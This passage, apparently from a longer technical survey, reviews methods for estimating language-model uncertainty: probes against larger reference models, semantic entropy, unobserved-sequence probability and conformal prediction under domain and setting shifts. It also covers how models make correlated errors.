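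For an answer $y$, write $p(y)$ for the model's first prediction and $p(y\mid y)$ for its prediction after seeing $y$ once. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities for pairs of answers match how often they occur, its expected squared error is

$$p(y)\,\big(p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big).$$

For the biased coins this is $0.5\times(0.82-0.5)=0.16$. That is correct, because the true probability is always 0.4 away from the model's 0.5.

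The ratio $p(y)/p(y\mid y)$ also bounds the probability that an answer is false. Suppose a model gives the answer "7" a probability of 0.1 when asked for a digit of π. If the model hasn't learned the digit, adding "7" to the prompt raises this probability to 1, so the ratio is 0.1 and the answer has up to a 90% chance of being false. If it has learned the digit but experts phrase the answer in ten equally common ways, adding one phrasing to the prompt doesn't change that phrasing's probability, so the ratio is 1.

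In the image experiments, the best version of this method predicted squared errors of 0.054 and 0.153, close to the actual errors of 0.052 and 0.150. But the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, as the guarantees require. A small language model trained on statements about π sometimes gave ratios above 1, which a calibrated model never would. The largest ratios, around 10,000 or more, tended to occur when the sampled answer was malformed and unlike the training data. Most long prefixes in a web corpus have only one continuation, so training a general language model this way would require collecting many second answers.

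### A larger model as the reference

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model in place of the true next-token distribution. They took tokens where LLaMA 7B was uncertain, with an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, and compared its predictions with those of a model with 30 or 65 billion parameters. If the larger model was almost certain of the next token, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to recognise these tokens without access to the larger model.

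On Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, while the best threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54. The probes, trained only on Wikipedia, also worked on other kinds of text, though less well.

| Test text | LLaMA 7B, reference 30B | LLaMA 7B, reference 65B | Pythia 1.4B, reference 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
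| Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| European Parliament | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

These figures come from an easier version of the task, which left out tokens where the larger model was only moderately certain. With those tokens included, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

They also tried a test that needs neither a probe nor a larger model. They showed the model the prompt with a candidate next token, repeated the prompt, and checked whether the model copied the candidate. Like Johnson and colleagues' method, the test relies on a model being easier to sway when it lacks knowledge. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but 0.53 or 0.54 for the Pythia models, which is close to chance.

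A larger model shows what a smaller one could have learned, which is useful for deciding when to consult the larger one. The comparison is less informative about extrapolation, because the two models in each pair had the same architecture and training data. If the data don't determine the next token, the larger model may be just as uncertain, or certain without good reason. The probes were also trained only on tokens where the small model was uncertain, so they weren't designed to find its confident mistakes.

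### Sampling several answers

Another approach is to ask one model the same question several times. Different wordings can mean the same thing, so semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* uses the example question "What is the capital of Germany?", for which "Berlin" and "It's Berlin" would count as one answer. If eight of ten answers mean Berlin and two mean Bonn, the entropy is 0.72 bits.

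A few samples can easily miss an answer. If the model gives some answer a probability of 5%, ten samples all miss it 60% of the time. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, therefore calculate the total probability of all the answers that never came up. In their example, a model begins its answer with "vatican" 80% of the time, then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. Once both answers have appeared, the probability of everything else is

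$$1-0.8\times0.6-0.8\times0.4=1-0.48-0.32=0.2.$$

The calculation has to include the probability of stopping. Otherwise, "vatican" would get the full 0.8, which already includes "vatican city".

On 500 trivia questions, this missing probability predicted whether Falcon-40B's answer was right about as well as the entropy over sampled answers did. It worked equally well with a single sample, while the performance of the entropy methods depended on the number of samples. However, it counts differently worded answers as different even when they mean the same thing. If the only sample is "vatican", the missing probability is 0.52, even though most of that is the probability of "vatican city".

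Sampling one model repeatedly can't show how another model would answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy separated these errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The low AUROC follows almost by definition, since they selected these errors for their consistency. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

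Probes trained on answers marked right or wrong did better on the consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a probe on a second language model given the same answer raised the AUROCs to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer.

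### Probes trained on other questions

These probes need marked answers, which are hardest to get for unfamiliar questions. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes on data increasingly different from the test questions. They rated each score by how well it picked out the worst answers for rejection, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on short-answer questions. The distance method combines distances between token embeddings with the answer's probability.

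| Training data of the probe | Hidden states | Attention (two layers) | Distance method | Answer probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other question dataset | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Several summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

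The probability the model gave its answer, which requires no training, beat nearly every probe trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on. Probes trained separately on each dataset worked well, so the hidden states still contained the information, but its relation to correctness changed between datasets. For long answers, no method scored above 0.12 outside its training dataset, and the answer's probability did no better than chance.

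Stacey and colleagues then combined the hidden-state probe with the answer's probability, relying more on the probability for questions further from the probe's training data. The combination scored 0.66 on the same dataset. On the three largest shifts it scored 0.57, no better than the probability alone.

The last column stays at 0.57 because the test questions were the same in every row and only the probe's training data changed. The constant value doesn't show that probability is reliable on unfamiliar prompts, since all of the questions came from established public datasets, which may well have been in Llama's training data.

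Other evaluations were more encouraging. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a score built from a few interpretable features held up better than a hidden-state probe when both were trained on one of three datasets and tested on another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the ranking of methods changed little between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. However, the top-ranked method can keep its position on a new dataset even if its accuracy falls sharply.

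### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a score, with a guarantee that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. It needs a calibration set of prompts with known answers. A common score for each calibration prompt is 1 minus the model's probability for the right answer. With 99 such prompts, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new prompt, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, these are all the answers with a probability of at least 0.2.

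The guarantee requires the new prompt to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, meaning that shuffling all 100 wouldn't change their joint probability. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model's sets will be large. But the 90% is an average over prompts, so if 5% of prompts concern an unfamiliar subject, the sets could miss the right answer to every one of them and still meet the target.

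The ranking argument fails if the new prompts come from a different source, because their scores may tend to be higher. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 models on one school or university subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model fell well short of the 90% target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

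Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Suppose that moving a distance $d$ between embeddings changes the distribution of scores by at most $Ld$ in total variation distance. Under some further independence assumptions, the chance that the set contains the right answer is at least

$$1-\alpha-2L\bar d,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the target and $\bar d$ is the expected weighted distance between the new prompt and the calibration prompts. The last term has the same form as the bound $2\lambda\delta$ for slowly changing models, and the same weakness. With $L=1$ and $\bar d=0.05$, a target of 90% guarantees only 80%, and nobody can check $L$ in the new subject without knowing the right answers there. In the experiments, the weighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models at the cost of modestly larger sets. It also requires a batch of prompts from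 the new subject, so it can't be used for a single unexpected prompt.

The guarantee can fail when a setting changes, even if the model and the kind of questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. Lowering the temperature makes a model's probabilities more extreme. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.25 and the only alternative has 0.75. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the right answer then drops out of the set.

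On a hard multiple-choice benchmark, eight models averaged 90.2% coverage when the settings were the same for calibration and use. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%. In other combinations of settings, coverage fell slightly or exceeded the target.

### When the models agree and are wrong

Comparing models' answers to estimate uncertainty works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models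 from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

This is consistent with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because their figure also counts questions where the second model was right, while Kim and colleagues' figures include only questions where both models were wrong. Some of the agreement may simply come from a tempting wrong option, a mistake in the answer key, or a preference for the same letter among models that guess. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models beyond their overall skill, but the pattern depended mostly on one small model.

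*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as causes. The correlations are weaker evidence for these causes than they look, because accurate forecasters also make correlated errors. If an event has a 50% chance and three perfect forecasters all give it 50%, their errors are identical whether or not it happens.

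Suppose the training data contain a popular misconception, and three models each give the resulting wrong answer a probability of 95%. Their disagreement is 0 bits. A larger model trained on the same data probably assigns that answer a high probability too, and repeated samples nearly always give the same answer. A conformal set with a threshold of 0.8 contains only the wrong answer. Extrapolation uncertainty could also be 0 here, as it was after "ba" in the three-token example. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the training data, such as a measurement or another source.
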